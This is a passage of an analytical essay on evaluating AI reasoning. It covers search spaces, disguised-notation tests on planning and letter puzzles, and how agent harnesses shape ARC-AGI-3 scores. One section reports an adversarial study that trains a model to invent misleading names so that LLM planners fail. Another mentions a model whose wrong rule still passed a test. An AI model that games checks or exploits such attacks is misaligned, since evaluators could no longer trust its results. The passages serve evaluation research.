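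Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the formula to allow four more terms and rescaled its polynomials to avoid numerical errors. ShinkaEvolve and both baselines then reached 0.3482. The reformulation improved the bound by 0.0039, about 20 times the improvement from searching within the old formula. The choice of search method made no visible difference in either search space.

Better formulations give bounds well below even 0.3482. Mathematicians already had a bound of 0.3283 from a different family of polynomials. In Georgiev and colleagues' experiments, AlphaEvolve reached 0.3216 when it was given that family and told to search for the positions of certain roots. Other mathematicians have announced 0.3102, apparently using a kind of function that this formula does not fit well.

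When the space is so small that every method finds its best point, a tie is weak evidence that the methods are equally good. Gideoni and colleagues also shrank the spaces of three other problems, for instance by limiting the circles to a radius of 0.1, and all the methods again tied or nearly tied. These tests show that the space limits how good a result any method can find, but not that the methods are equally good at finding the best result when it is hard to reach.

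The prompt also affected the results. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles includes expert hints, such as placing larger circles near the centre. ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in all three runs with these hints and in one of three without them. The same hints made both baselines worse, lowering independent sampling from 2.632 to 2.626 and sequential sampling from 2.636 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the hints address mistakes typical of ShinkaEvolve. If so, the effect of the hints depends on the search method, and giving every system the same expert prompt is not automatically fair.

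In another experiment, the systems designed agents, each a sequence of calls to a small language model that answers competition mathematics questions. During the search, each design answered 30 questions three times, and the systems kept the highest-scoring design. On the next year's questions, all the automatically designed agents did worse than a simple hand-written one, which asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer.

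The cause was noise, since choosing the best of dozens of designs on so few answers is mostly a matter of luck. When Gideoni and colleagues tested the chosen designs ten times, the one from ShinkaEvolve beat the one from independent sampling with a probability of 0.49, about the same as a coin toss. They then added a step to independent sampling that retested the most promising designs before choosing one. The resulting agent was about as good as a majority vote over ten answers, so better evaluation helped more than a more elaborate search.

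### Where the search method did matter

In one case from the same study, the method made a difference. In ten machine-learning competitions with 24 hours each, sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, in six, while independent sampling did so in only two. The baselines differ mainly in whether the model can see earlier programs, so building on earlier work seems to have helped. Both baselines also needed an added step in which the model repaired its own code, because first attempts almost never ran.

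Gideoni and colleagues expect their results to hold at much larger budgets, and some evidence from theorem proving supports this. There, every system can work on the same formal statement in the same proof language, so the search space can be held fixed. *OEIS Open* (2026) describes an elaborate version of AlphaProof Nexus, Google DeepMind's system, that evolves a population of partial proofs and can send individual steps to a specialised prover. *h1* (2026) compares this version with the h1 prover on six problems posed by Paul Erdős. Averaged over the problems, the elaborate system succeeded in 71.67 percent of single attempts and h1 in 68.75 percent. But h1 failed every attempt at one of the problems because the proof checker ran out of time.

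The second autocorrelation inequality shows why results from a $20 budget may not generalise. All three methods in that comparison scored between 0.87 and 0.90, close to AlphaEvolve's original 0.8962. Those scores were not a ceiling, since AlphaEvolve later reached 0.961 with a function made of 50,000 steps.

Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2026), in *ImprovEvolve*, kept an existing evolutionary engine but had the language model write three parts of an optimiser instead of a complete one. The parts create a starting solution, improve a solution, and disturb one. A fixed loop alternates between disturbing and improving, with smaller and smaller disturbances, and never accepts a worse result. The score on the inequality rose from 0.9478 to 0.9512. It reached 0.9626 after people edited the program so that it could start from AlphaEvolve's solution.

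This change belongs on both sides of the grid. The three parts are a new representation for the language model, and the loop around them is a new search method. Neither is much use without the other, so an evaluator can test the new package against the old one but can't sensibly divide the gain between the representation and the method.

### When the model chooses the formulation

People chose the search space in most of these experiments, though that is no longer always true. Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, including Crouzeix's conjecture, which limits how large a polynomial of a matrix can be. AlphaEvolve looks for extreme examples, so it could have refuted the conjecture but could not have proved it.

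In August 2026 Emiel Lorist and Felix Schwenninger published a solution. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), they credit OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Pro with exploring strategies and finding the lead they followed, but they developed, checked and wrote the final proof themselves. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's Aletheia has produced several papers with minimal human intervention.

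In such cases the formulation is part of what the system achieved and should not be credited to the designers. An evaluator can still find out which part of the system mattered with the crossed design, giving the model's formulation and a human one to both the full system and a simple baseline. If the baseline also succeeds with the model's formulation, the model's main contribution was the formulation, not the search. Lorist and Schwenninger's disclosure records who proposed what, but it is not an experiment of this kind.

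Jeong and colleagues' architecture search allows a more direct test because the language model builds the space and a separate algorithm searches it. On seven of the tasks, the model received only the data, its dimensions and the scoring method, without a name or description. The system still averaged 13.06 percent error, compared with 15.04 percent for the best of six conventional methods on each task.

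The separate search also reliably improved on the model's own best network on three of six tasks, with ten repeats per task. On a fourth task, about fluid flow, the result depended on which language model had built the space. One model's space had no meaningful alternative to the most important layers, and the search algorithm found no improvement. Another model had included a lighter version of those layers, and the algorithm selected it and improved the network.

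## Does the ability survive when the same problem is written differently?

An evaluator can test different combinations of search method and search space only if the two can be separated within the system. In commercial language models they usually can't be, so researchers who study these models change the problem instead. In a rewriting test, the evaluator gives a solver the same problem in a different but equivalent notation and checks whether the solver does as well as before.

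The rewritten problem must be strictly equivalent to the original. Suppose someone gives each name in a puzzle its own new name and uses it throughout. Each position and legal move in the old puzzle then matches exactly one in the new puzzle, and the shortest solution has the same number of steps. A general solver should do equally well on both. The same applies to replacing the symbols, or to reordering the rules if their order has no meaning.

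Other rewrites change the difficulty of the problem itself. Amarel's reformulations of the river crossing kept the answer but reduced the number of positions, so even a general solver could find the later versions easier. A rewrite can also add work, for example by making the solver count through a list to find something it could previously recall.

### Physics, not advice

An AI planner receives a list of possible actions, a starting state and a goal, and looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. GPS did this too. For a long time, each research group had its own notation, so comparing two planners could require someone to translate the problems by hand. Drew McDermott led the design of a shared language for the first international planning competition in 1998.

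According to its manual, *PDDL*, the Planning Domain Definition Language should express the "physics" of a domain, which covers the relations that exist, the actions that are possible and what those actions do. Most planners of the time also needed "advice", but McDermott's maxim for the language was "physics, not advice". In a world of blocks, the physics includes the rule that a hand can pick up a block only if the hand is empty and nothing is on top of the block. Telling the planner never to move a block that is already in its final place, with everything beneath it also in place, would be advice. That rule removes much of the search, so whoever writes it has solved part of the problem.

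In the 2000 competition, developers of "hand-tailored" planners could write extra knowledge, or advice, for each domain. These planners competed separately from those that received only a description of the domain's actions and their effects. The 1998 competition had included an early rewriting test, McDermott's "mystery" domain. It was a delivery problem disguised by meaningless names for its objects and actions, so a planner that looked up stored advice under the word "truck" would have found none.

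### Advice in the order of the lines

Howe and Dahlman (2002), in *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning*, tested the common assumption that trivial changes to a problem file don't affect planners. They took 410 problems from the 2000 competition and made ten shuffled copies of each, changing only the order of the actions and of each action's preconditions (the conditions that must hold before a planner can use the action).

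All 13 planners tested, some of them versions of the same program, solved some copies of a problem but failed on others that were written differently. The least sensitive planner did this on 14 of the 410 problems and the most sensitive on 167, or 41 percent. Some of the most sensitive planners used a method called Graphplan, which was supposed to be less vulnerable to such changes.

Vallati, Hutter and colleagues (2015), in *On the Effective Configuration of Planning Domain Models*, searched for good orders instead of shuffling at random. For each combination of six planners and seven domains, they let an automatic tuning program try different orders for up to five days, then tested the resulting order on about 50 new problems. In Depots, a domain about moving crates, the planner Yahsp solved 88 percent of the test problems with the original order. With the new order it solved all of them,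 each in under ten seconds. In a domain based on Tetris, Probe went from 17 to 52 percent and overtook Madagascar, which stayed at 39. Reordering changed which planner was best in three of the seven domains.

They also simulated a whole competition three times: with the original files, with orders tuned separately for each planner, and with the single most helpful order they had found for each domain. Tuning for each planner changed the ranking only by putting Probe ahead of Madagascar. The table compares the competition scores for the original files and the most helpful order:

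| Place | Original files | Most helpful order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yahsp (297) | Yahsp (306) |
| 2 | LPG (168) | LPG (189) |
| 3 | Madagascar (121) | Probe (173) |
| 4 | Probe (112) | Jasper (123) |
| 5 | Mercury (91) | Madagascar (119) |
| 6 | Jasper (90) | Mercury (105) |

The top two kept their places, and everyone below them moved. Jasper rose from last to fourth.

Order probably matters because planners often face several options that look equally good, and many take whichever comes first in the file. In Depots, Yahsp did best when the file listed "load" early and "drop" late. Plans in this domain usually load crates near the start, so the order of the file resembled the order of the plan. A file that contains only physics can therefore still guide the planner, even if its author didn't intend it to. Vallati and colleagues looked for orders that helped, so their gains are larger than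 an ordinary author would produce by accident. Howe and Dahlman's random shuffles are a better guide to the usual effect. A later study, *On the Importance of Domain Model Configuration for Automated Planning Engines* (2020), reports speedups of up to 25 times from reordering, with no significant effect on plan quality.

### Blocksworld in disguise

Renaming makes no difference to these planners, because they never use the meaning of a name. Language models do use it. Researchers have tested them mostly on Blocksworld, a planning version of the blocks world in which a hand has to rearrange stacks of blocks. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) lists 20 disguised vocabularies for it, including these two:

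| Ordinary action | Real words | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| pick up | attack | tltezi |
| put down | succumb | jchntg |
| stack | overcome | deesdu |
| unstack | feast | xavirm |

The problem statement still explains exactly when each action is possible and what it changes, so a solver that follows the rules loses nothing.

Early language models did badly even with ordinary names. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), people scored 78 percent in a preliminary comparison, while GPT-3 and BLOOM solved none of the five-block problems. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) tested o1-preview, a model OpenAI released in 2024 that reasons at length before it answers. The model solved 97.8 percent of 600 problems with ordinary names, 52.8 percent when misleading real words replaced the names, and 37.3 percent when random strings did. Earlier models solved a few percent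 with the real words and none with the strings. According to *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), the classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 disguised problems in about a quarter of a second each.

The size of the drop can depend on how much of the vocabulary changes. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B, a 2024 model, the same 40 Blocksworld problems with more and more of the names replaced by meaningless ones. It solved 27 problems with the original names, 19 with half of them replaced, and 16 with all of them replaced. The model wrote more plans with malformed actions or actions that were not possible at that point, but it never refused to answer.

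For the strongest models, the gap has since become small. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, whose results now include a model from 2026, generated 360 new problems in eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks. They gave each one to the models with ordinary names and again with random strings for every action, relation and object. The table shows how many problems each solver got right:

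| Solver | All 360, ordinary names | All 360, random names | 45 Blocksworld, ordinary names | 45 Blocksworld, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 | 29 | 29 |

When researchers removed every meaningful word from planning problems, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 6 percent fewer. Gemini 3 Pro solved more Blocksworld problems in this form than in the original wording. On the reworded problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched Scorpion Maidu, which won its track in the 2023 planning competition.

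Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised a disguised domain from its structure, for instance by working out that a grid with things to push must be the puzzle game Sokoban. This happened in four of the eight domains, and there the model may have drawn on what it had read about them. But its losses don't suggest that recognition kept its scores up, because it solved seven fewer problems both in the four domains it recognised (from 104 to 97) and in the four it never recognised (from 141 to 134).

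### Paying for the same score with more work

A solver can keep its score when a problem is rewritten and still depend on the original names. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning for the disguised problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, the word fragments a language model reads and writes.

Benterki, Vain and colleagues (2026), in *ALBI*, found the same thing in inductive logic programming. Like Popper, their system proposes rules and tests them against examples, but it uses a language model to propose them. They ran it on 30 tasks from Popper's benchmark, then replaced every relation name, such as "parent", with a label like "p1". They call this metamorphic testing, a software engineering term for checking that a program's results stay consistent when its input changes in a known way.

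| Model | Tasks solved, either version | Average rounds, meaningful names | Average rounds, labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 of 30 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 of 30 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 of 30 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Benterki and colleagues take the perfect scores as evidence of robust symbolic reasoning. That is reasonable, but when every model scores 100 percent, the scores can't reveal a small loss of ability, and the extra rounds suggest there was one. A task also counts as solved when the rules fit the supplied examples. On one task, GPT-5.4 Pro simplified a correct rule into a wrong one that still passed. The names helped the models find answers sooner, and on harder tasks they might also raise the scores.

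### Names that mislead

The words "attack" and "feast" don't just remove a hint. They already mean something else, which could get in the way. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, measured how much harm names can do. They trained a small language model to invent vocabularies, and rewarded it whenever a larger model's plan failed. A symbolic solver confirmed that each renamed problem still had a solution. They used Blocksworld and an easy task in which the solver must fetch a key and open a door. The numbers are the percentage of successful plans:

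| Names | DeepSeek-R1, blocks | o4-mini, blocks | DeepSeek-R1, door | o4-mini, door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89 | 92 | 83 | 93 |
| Random English words | 56 | 44 | 73 | 57 |
| Deceptive names, untrained attacker | 55 | 72 | 63 | 70 |
| Deceptive names, trained attacker | 33 | 40 | 14 | 16 |

All four versions of a task are logically the same problem. If an evaluator had used only random words on the door task, DeepSeek-R1 would have seemed fairly robust, scoring 73 percent against 83. If the evaluator had used only the trained attacker's names, it would have seemed unable to plan at all.

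Obadinma and Zhu asked DeepSeek-R1 to guess the ordinary meaning of each name, and it got most of them right. When they rewrote the tasks using its guesses, it planned well again. The model could work out most of the meanings but didn't use this ability while planning. Allowing up to three attempts, with feedback from a program that checks plans, also raised its success, from 33 to 76 percent on Blocksworld with the trained attacker's names.

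The experiment tested models from 2025, and the strongest models of 2026 may handle such names better. It also measures a worst case, since ordinary authors don't pick names to make readers fail. Random strings are the fairer test of general ability, because they remove the help that names give without being chosen to make the model fail.

### Altered alphabets

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) compared GPT-3 with 57 students on letter puzzles like those Copycat solved, such as "if abcd changes to abce, what does ijkl change to?" GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types of problem. Critics suspected that the model was relying on its familiarity with the alphabet, which is one of the most common sequences in text.

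Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave people and three GPT models puzzles that used a made-up alphabet, which was printed above each question. In some versions they moved between 2 and 20 letters, and in others they used symbols that aren't letters. Suppose "e" and "m" trade places. Then "m" follows "d" and "e" follows "l", so if abcd changes to abcm, ijkl should change to ijke. A solver who mistakenly uses the usual alphabet answers ijkm.

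With the altered alphabet, people's accuracy on simple puzzles stayed high, while the models' accuracy fell sharply. On harder puzzles, people and models both did poorly with either alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell also tested grids of digits with one entry missing. When they moved the gap away from the bottom right corner, the models again did much worse and people did not. When they replaced the digits with symbols, neither group's accuracy changed much. The models were therefore sensitive to particular rewrites, not to unfamiliar symbols in general.

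Webb, Holyoak and Lu, who ran the GPT-3 study, replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the altered alphabet made the task harder for reasons unrelated to analogy. They argued that a solver has to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, which requires precise counting, and language models were known to count badly. They let a version of GPT-4 write and run code, without telling it what to use the code for. It used the code to look up letter positions and did about as well as people, but did much worse without code.

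I think this reply refutes the claim that the models could not reason by analogy at all, but it doesn't answer all of the criticism. Lewis and Mitchell found that the models could usually name the next or previous letter in a made-up alphabet. So the difficulty was not simply in reading the list, though doing several look-ups within one puzzle may be much harder than doing one. GPT-3's original success still depended on a sequence it had memorized. Lewis and Mitchell tested no models trained for reasoning, so their results don't show how well current systems would do.

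Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues called such tests "counterfactual tasks" in 2023. One was addition in base nine, where 15 + 26 makes 42 instead of 41. GPT-4 did well above chance on many of the altered tasks but consistently worse than on the usual versions. Strictly speaking, adding in base nine is a different problem, not the same one in a new notation. The procedure is the same, but the solver has to suppress a habit, which would slow people down too. Such a test can show how far a skill depends on practice with the usual case, but human scores are needed to tell whether the drop is unusual.

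### ARC as digits, pictures and objects

ARC's coloured grids and rows of digits contain the same information but suit different solvers. A vertical line is obvious in a picture, but its cells are far apart when the grid is written out as text, row by row.

In 2023 Yudong Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved only 13 of 50 simple ARC tasks when they gave it the grids as text. It solved nearly twice as many when they used ARGA, a graph-based solver their group had built, to turn each grid into a list of objects with their colours, sizes and positions. To make these lists, ARGA had to decide which cells belong together, which is often the hardest part of an ARC task. The gain shows that GPT-4 could use a description in terms of objects, but part of the credit belongs to ARGA's designers.

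The 2023 comparison of people with GPT-4 on ConceptARC found that the version of GPT-4 that reads images did much worse than the text version on the simplest tasks. Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues found that by 2025 the best reasoning models about matched human accuracy on ConceptARC when they read the grids as text, but their accuracy dropped sharply when they saw pictures. A high ARC score from text is therefore weak evidence of how well a model can solve the puzzles as people see them, though the drop could come from poor vision rather than poor reasoning.

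A stricter test of notation would keep the text format and change only which digit stands for which colour. Apart from black, usually the background, the particular colours rarely matter to a task's rule. Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code without being given it, so the test should check whether it scores as well with a different code. The test would be less informative for HRM and similar models, which should pass because they were trained on recoloured copies of every task.

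### People are sensitive to wording too

In 1985, the psychologists Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Herbert Simon compared several versions of the Towers of Hanoi that have exactly the same positions and moves. In one version, three monsters pass crystal globes to each other, so the globes correspond to the disks and the monsters to the pegs. In another, each monster keeps its globe but can change the globe's size, so the monsters correspond to the disks and the sizes to the pegs.

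People took, on average, 16 times as long to solve the hardest versions as the easiest. The search space was identical, so its size could not explain the difference. The researchers traced it to how much a person had to hold in mind. Awkward rules used up the memory people needed for planning, so they could not plan two moves ahead until they had learned the rules well enough to apply them with little effort. Only then did they make rapid progress.

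If a model takes longer to solve a disguised problem, or fails more often within a fixed limit, that alone doesn't set it apart from people. Someone who solves the peg version quickly and the monster version slowly can still have general ability. A drop much larger than people show on the same rewrite, as in the simple letter puzzles, does need explaining.

### What failing and passing prove

If the rewritten problem is equivalent to the original, a large drop in performance shows that the original result depended on the notation. GPT-4.1 solved 20 planning problems with ordinary names and none with random ones, so those 20 successes are no evidence that it could plan from the stated rules alone. But an evaluator can't tell from the drop whether the old notation helped the model or the new one hurt it. DeepSeek-R1 failed with the attacker's names largely because those names hurt it, while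 its smaller drop with random English words may reflect both effects.

An evaluator can separate the two causes by using several rewrites. If harm from the new names is the main cause, scores should fall further as the names change from random strings to ordinary but irrelevant words to deliberately misleading ones. The evaluator can also supply the key that translates the new names back into the old ones. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* argues that a model that can combine reasoning steps should then recover most of its score. If it doesn't, it has trouble combining translation with planning, which is a real limit but a different one from not knowing how to plan.

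Passing a rewritten problem shows only that the result does not depend on the features the rewrite changed. For example, changing the names does not affect the planner Scorpion Maidu, but planners of its type can fail when the contents of the input file are reordered. A model may also have seen the rewrite before. The vocabulary with "attack" and "feast" has been public for years, so newly generated random strings are safer.

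A program that passes may also be relying on knowledge that the rewrite carries over unchanged. GPS would pass almost any renaming test. If someone renamed every symbol in a logic problem, and did the same in the list of rules and the table of connections, GPS would take exactly the same steps, because renaming doesn't change the knowledge that Newell and his colleagues built into the rules and the table.

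## How much of an AI agent's score belongs to the software around the model?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, such as playing a game or repairing a program. The model itself only turns an input into a reply, and it starts each step without any record of earlier ones unless the software around it, called the harness, sends one. The harness therefore affects everything the agent does.

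In a game, a turn typically starts with the harness converting the screen into text or a picture and combining it with instructions and a record of earlier turns. A model can read only a limited amount at once, so the harness drops or shortens part of the record when it gets too long. The model then reasons, usually in text the user doesn't see, and replies. If the reply calls a tool, for instance to run a short program, the harness runs the tool and sends back the result. If the reply contains a move, the harness makes that move in the game, and the next turn begins.

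A harness can give a model general facilities, such as memory or the ability to run programs, that are useful for almost any long task. It can also supply knowledge about the task, such as a hint about how to win or a routine that finds the walls on one game's map. Such knowledge does the same job as GPS's table of connections, and the credit for it belongs to whoever wrote it. How to treat general facilities is less obvious, and much of the dispute over the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark has been about them.

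### Games without instructions

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 as a successor to its grid puzzles. It has 135 short games, each divided into levels. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it.

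In *ARC-AGI-3*, an agent's score depends on how few moves it needs. If a good human tester finished a level in *h* moves and the agent takes *a*, the level earns (*h*/*a*)², with a small bonus for beating the human. An agent that takes twice as many moves as the human gets 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. Later levels carry more weight, so in a game with five levels the first counts for 1/15 of the total and the last for 5/15.

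Only moves in the game itself count toward the score. If an agent writes its own simulation of the game and tries a thousand plans in it, none of those attempts count, so a harness that lets the model run code can raise the score by moving trial and error out of the game.

Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and reserves the other 55 for its contest. The public games are easier and share few mechanics with the private ones.

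### A rule against harnesses

ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses, showed them three of the public games, and then tried the harnesses on the whole public set. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of a game called TR87. On another game, BP35, it scored 0 with or without the harness.

The foundation concluded that the models could evidently read the grids and send moves, so the interface was not holding them back. It also concluded that harnesses built for the benchmark did not measure general progress, because good results on games the designers had seen did not carry over to new ones. The example supports the first conclusion better than the second. Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers had seen, so the harness carried over to one unfamiliar game and failed on another.

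*ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes two ways of overfitting a system to a test. In task-specific overfitting, the designers know which games they will test the system on. In an extreme example, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100 percent on every public game by replaying human moves. In domain-specific overfitting, the designers prepare the system for games of the same type, either by training it on thousands of imitations of them, as ARC Prize suspects happened with the first two versions of ARC, or by writing strategies into the harness. Hidden games protect only weakly against domain-specific overfitting, since a good strategy for games with unknown rules may also work on them.

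ARC Prize therefore decided to publish official scores only for models that had no special preparation and no harness. The prompt included little beyond the fact that the model was playing a game and had to win. Results with harnesses went on a separate community leaderboard, which ARC Prize does not check. At launch, Opus 4.6 led the official list with 0.5 percent.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 recordings of two newer models, which scored 0.43 and 0.18 percent. The models often noticed what a key did without working out what it was for. They also mistook the games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban, and spent moves testing the wrong theory. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a false idea, while GPT-5.5 would mention the right one and then move on to others. ARC Prize treated all of this as evidence about the models.

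### OpenAI's objection

Part of the score was evidence about the harness, the software around the model. Even the official set-up had a harness, since some program had to choose what the model saw on each turn. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), that program sent back the earlier moves and the model's brief visible comments but discarded the private reasoning after every move. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the program also dropped the oldest part.

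With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on the semi-private games and 13.3 percent on the public ones. OpenAI then ran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products, ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. One setting keeps the private reasoning from earlier turns, and the other, compaction, replaces old turns with a summary instead of deleting them. The score rose to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on these games.

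GPT-5.5 drifts, as one would expect of a player that has to work out the game again before every move. Opus 4.7's tendency to stick with a wrong theory is harder to explain by forgetting.

The two settings contain no knowledge of the games, so they are not overfitting by either of ARC Prize's definitions. The foundation can fairly reply that its official harness treats every company's model the same way and lets a model save any notes for later. But the foundation also compares models with people, and the human testers remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so discarding a model's reasoning after every move gives it a handicap the testers did not have.

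Other harnesses went much further than memory. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe Schema, which makes the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and plan its moves inside it. Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games give an idea of what each type of help is worth:

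| Harness around GPT-5.6 Sol | Public games (%) |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official harness | 13.3 |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3 |
| Schema | 95.35 |

The last step is larger than the first, and it includes the human-supplied idea of treating an unknown game as a program to reconstruct. The figure is probably somewhat too high, because Zeng and colleagues used a higher reasoning setting to replay every game that scored below 80, and kept the better result. They also used only public games.

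### Two scores for one model

In September 2026 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses and reported both results. The Standard harness is the plain one, in which the model can carry forward notes of its own choosing. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own features for keeping reasoning and compacting long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six levels of reasoning effort, four of which appear here:

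| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The better scores were also cheaper. The best Standard run cost about $26,000 and the best Provider Adapter run about $19,000.

In the bottom row, the model does no private reasoning, so the adapter has little reasoning to preserve, yet its advantage is still 61.5 points. Most of that probably comes from summarising old turns instead of deleting them. Oddly, Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because, without private reasoning, the model did its thinking in its visible replies, which the Standard harness keeps.

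Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 and presented the difference as progress between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two numbers came from different harnesses, and that TNW, a technology news site, had itself made this comparison. With the Standard harness, the fair comparison is 62.7 against 7.8, which is still a large gain. The headline goes too far in the other direction, though, because Sol did not get anywhere near 99.9 percent with similar help:

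| Model, at maximum effort | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, old turns summarised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra (semi-private games) | 62.7 | 98.6 |

Replacing Sol with the newer model, Astra, adds 49 points without the harness and 60 with it. Adding the harness raises Sol's score by 25 points and Astra's by 36. Because Sol played the easier games, the real difference between the models is probably larger. Both changes were needed for a nearly perfect score, and the newer model contributed more than the harness.

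ARC Prize now reports both types of result. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100 percent. Faisal (2026) explains in *ARC Prize 2026* that the model used the Provider Adapter. The result is therefore comparable with GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9 percent, not its score of 62.7 percent.

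### What forgetting costs

OpenAI changed two settings at once and reported only their joint effect. In *When the Harness Decides Success*, Lencevicius (2026) tried to separate the parts, starting with an artificial task that isolates forgetting.

In this task, the model learns a fact, works through many routine steps, and then has to choose the fact from ten options. In some versions it can look the fact up again, at the cost of an extra step, and in others it can't. One harness kept the full record, and another kept only the most recent 24,000 tokens, which no longer included the fact. The table shows how often OpenAI's low-cost model GPT-6 Luna chose correctly in 200 attempts:

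| | Fact can be looked up again | Fact cannot be looked up |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 200 | 200 |
| Recent turns only | 200 | 15 |

Fifteen out of 200 is about what guessing would give. Claude Haiku 5.5, from a different company, showed the same pattern. It got 200 right when it could look the fact up and none when it couldn't, because it declined to guess.

Lencevicius acknowledges that a model is bound to fail once it has lost a fact it can't recover. The same cut in memory did not lower the success rate when the fact was still available in the environment, and this contrast is the informative part. ARC-AGI-3 lies between these cases, because an agent that forgets what a key does can press it again, but every extra press lowers its score.

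Lencevicius also tried adding one sentence that invited the model to write down anything it wanted to remember. GPT-6 Luna then succeeded in 28.5 percent of the cases in which it couldn't look the fact up. Its notes contained the fact in only 21.5 percent of those cases, and it answered all of these correctly. When the harness replaced old turns with a summary and also invited notes, the model seems to have kept its own conclusions more reliably than its observations. It succeeded 92 percent of the time with facts it had worked out from clues, but only 43 percent of the time with facts it had simply seen.

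### Splitting the gap into parts

For the second experiment, Lencevicius ran Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public ARC-AGI-3 games. He moved from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter in three steps, each meant to change one component:

| Old turns | Invitation to take notes | Earlier reasoning sent back | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| deleted (Standard) | yes | no | 9.24 |
| summarised | yes | no | 63.08 |
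| summarised | no | no | 36.32 |
| summarised (Provider Adapter) | no | yes | 71.83 |

Summaries alone closed 86 percent of the gap between the two harnesses. Removing the invitation to take notes lowered the score by 27 points, and sending back the model's reasoning raised it by 36. With summaries and notes, the model came within nine points of the Provider Adapter without using any feature specific to Google. Notes and retained reasoning may partly serve the same purpose, so that each helps less when the other is present. Lencevicius ran four of the eight possible combinations of the three components, none with both notes and retained reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether this is true.

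He acknowledges that the numbers are weak. He tested one model and counted one run for each harness and game. When he repeated a Standard run on one game, it scored 18 instead of 58. On the same game, a run without notes or retained reasoning broke down because requests for a summary kept coming back empty. When he raised the length limit for summaries and ran it again, the score fell from 71 to 18. Counting the earlier run would have lowered the share of the gap due to retained reasoning from 57 to 35 percent. He also picked the games partly because the two harnesses were known to differ widely on them, so the shares may not apply to the other games.

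Lencevicius also examined the published runs of the same model on all 25 public games. From the fourth level onwards, the Provider Adapter cleared 63 of the 75 levels it reached, and the Standard harness cleared 15 of 26. The two were much closer on the first two levels, at 47 of 50 and 39 of 47. The gap would widen like this if forgetting mattered more as the record grew. But a run stops at the first level it fails, so, as he warns, these rates are mostly another way of reporting where the runs ended.

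### Systems built for hidden games

Competitors in ARC Prize's 2026 contest ran open models offline on limited hardware and were free to prepare for this type of game. ARC Prize awarded its first interim prize to the Duck, an entry by Tufa Labs in which a small model plays by writing and running Python programs. Lencevicius reports that the Duck keeps a note from turn to turn, with headings for the world, the goal, the actions and the open questions. Those headings amount to advice about how to approach any game with hidden rules.

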